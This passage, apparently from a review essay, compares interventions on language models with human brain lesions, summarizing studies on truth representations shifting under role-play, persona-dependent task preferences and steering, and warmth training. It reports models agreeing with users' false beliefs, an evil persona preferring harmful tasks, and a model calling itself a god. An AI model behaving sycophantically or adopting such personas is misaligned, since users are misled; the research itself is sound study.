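Stronger evidence of overlap comes from the internal activity of trained models. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for a direction in the activity of Gemma 3 27B that separates true answers from false ones. They gave the model yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, together with each possible answer. They then calculated a margin for each question:

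margin = score of the true answer − score of the false answer

Suppose the true answer scores 3 and the false one −2. The margin is 5, and the direction separates them correctly. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the margin becomes −3 and the false answer lies on the "true" side.

Such a direction might track what the model is supposed to say rather than what is true. To guard against this, the researchers included examples from a game of "opposite day", in which the model gives wrong answers on purpose. They then replayed two conversations as though the model had taken part in them. In one, it discussed its own consciousness, and in the other, it praised the power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

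The margin turned negative for questions about the topic of each conversation but stayed positive for general science. The model's answers changed in a similar way:

| Correct answers to questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
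| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The model had not lost its knowledge of chakras. In a scripted argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth as the model switched sides, which could not have happened if the earlier answers had been erased. A science fiction story, clearly presented as fiction, had little effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes come from the model playing a role.

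This makes it harder to measure knowledge separately from character. A researcher who asked the model about chakras only after that conversation would conclude that it had no knowledge of them. Results for general facts were much more stable, so the problem is worst for questions on which the role implies a particular view.

### Preferences that depend on the role

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and calculated from the choices how strongly each model preferred each task. They found a direction in each model's activity that predicted those preferences. Harmless tasks scored 4.52 higher on this direction than harmful ones when Gemma-3-27B acted as its usual assistant, but 1.15 lower when it played an evil character.

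To check whether the wording of the instructions had caused the reversal, the researchers ran the same conversations through a separate model that only encodes the content of text. That model's scores still favoured the harmless tasks, which suggests that the direction follows the current character's preferences.

Adding the direction to one task in a pair and subtracting it from the other changed the choices of all six characters tested. On average, the chance of choosing a task rose from about 5% with the strongest steering against it to 95% with the strongest steering towards it. An assistant and an evil character can therefore share part of the mechanism for choosing even though they have different preferences. The overlap is only partial, because the direction's scores correlated at just .24 with the evil character's preferences.

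The same direction also separated true statements from false ones, by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in the other model. Developers train assistants to be accurate, so true statements may score highly because they are the kind an assistant favours, rather than because the direction marks truth itself. If so, part of what looks like knowledge inside the model is also a preference.

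### What warmth costs

To answer correctly, a model sometimes has to contradict the user as well as know the fact. Warmth training seems to affect whether it contradicts the user. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) added wrong beliefs to the questions, such as "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Warm models made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals on these questions. The gap was 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion, and 6.8 when the question contained neither a wrong belief nor an emotion.

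The warm models also wrote shorter replies, which tend to contain more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

Shi and colleagues had objected that training on casual conversations could cause such losses whatever their tone. In one experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers instructed three of the original models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy still fell, by up to 14 points in one model when users stated wrong beliefs, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than after training. The training material may therefore add to the loss, but it cannot be the only cause.

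Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the link comes from human writing. People who want to seem kind often soften the truth or avoid disagreement, so a model that learns to sound kind may learn to do the same. If so, training on replies that disagree kindly might break the link, though the researchers did not test this.

### The table for models

The results for models fit the same kind of table as those for patients:

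| Intervention | Knowledge | Character |
|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge | Lost: no better than chance on the hardest biology test after filtering | Unknown for ordinary facts; fewer misaligned choices (31%, against 45%) when the missing text was about AI |
| Changing character | Mostly spared on multiple-choice tests, but often less accurate in free answers | Changed: for example, warmer, more sarcastic or more malicious |

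No cell in the table for patients was marked "spared". In the table for language models, knowledge is marked "spared" after a change of character, with a qualification, but there is no evidence on whether character is spared when a model loses ordinary facts.

That gap should be easier to fill with models than with people. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could train the filtered and unfiltered versions identically as assistants and have judges rate how each behaves toward users over many conversations. They would need to leave out conversations about biology, where a model might seem evasive only because it lacks the information to answer.

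### How far a change to a model resembles a lesion

A surgeon can identify the tissue a stroke has destroyed, but training changes numbers, often throughout the network, without destroying any of its parts. The same parameters process every word of every conversation, as *Where is the Mind?* explains, so a change made for one purpose can easily affect another. Brain regions also have several functions, and vmPFC damage can affect both memory and emotion.

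Training also teaches new behaviour. A model that becomes malicious has usually been trained on thousands of examples of bad behaviour, whereas a man with bvFTD becomes unkind without practice, because his disease removes something that used to guide him. Filtering the training data comes closer to simply leaving something out, but it happens before the model has formed, so there is no earlier model for comparison.

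Steering changes a language model only temporarily, and a saved copy restores the original exactly, whereas most changes to patients are permanent. Even unlearning may suppress knowledge rather than erase it. Transient global amnesia, which passes within about a day, is a better human comparison for these reversible changes than H.M.'s permanent amnesia.

A model with fixed parameters resembles a person with hippocampal amnesia in one respect. Within a conversation, a mechanism called attention lets it draw on what came earlier, but the conversation doesn't change its parameters, so the next one starts afresh. Similarly, K.C. could work out what other people thought and felt during a conversation that he would soon forget.

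The causes are different. K.C. had lost nearly all of his hippocampus, while a model stops learning because its developers stop training it, and it can learn again if they resume. But a model with fixed parameters is more limited in another way, because it gains no lasting skill or self-knowledge from its conversations. H.M. learned to trace shapes in a mirror, and K.C. came to know his changed personality over the years.

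Developers can partly make up for this by letting a system save notes and read them later, much as H.C. relies on her smartphone. Such notes make it harder to tell whether unlearning has worked. Xu and colleagues conclude that testing the model alone cannot establish that information is gone from a system with memory outside its parameters. For example, a model that has unlearned someone's address may still find it in its notes.
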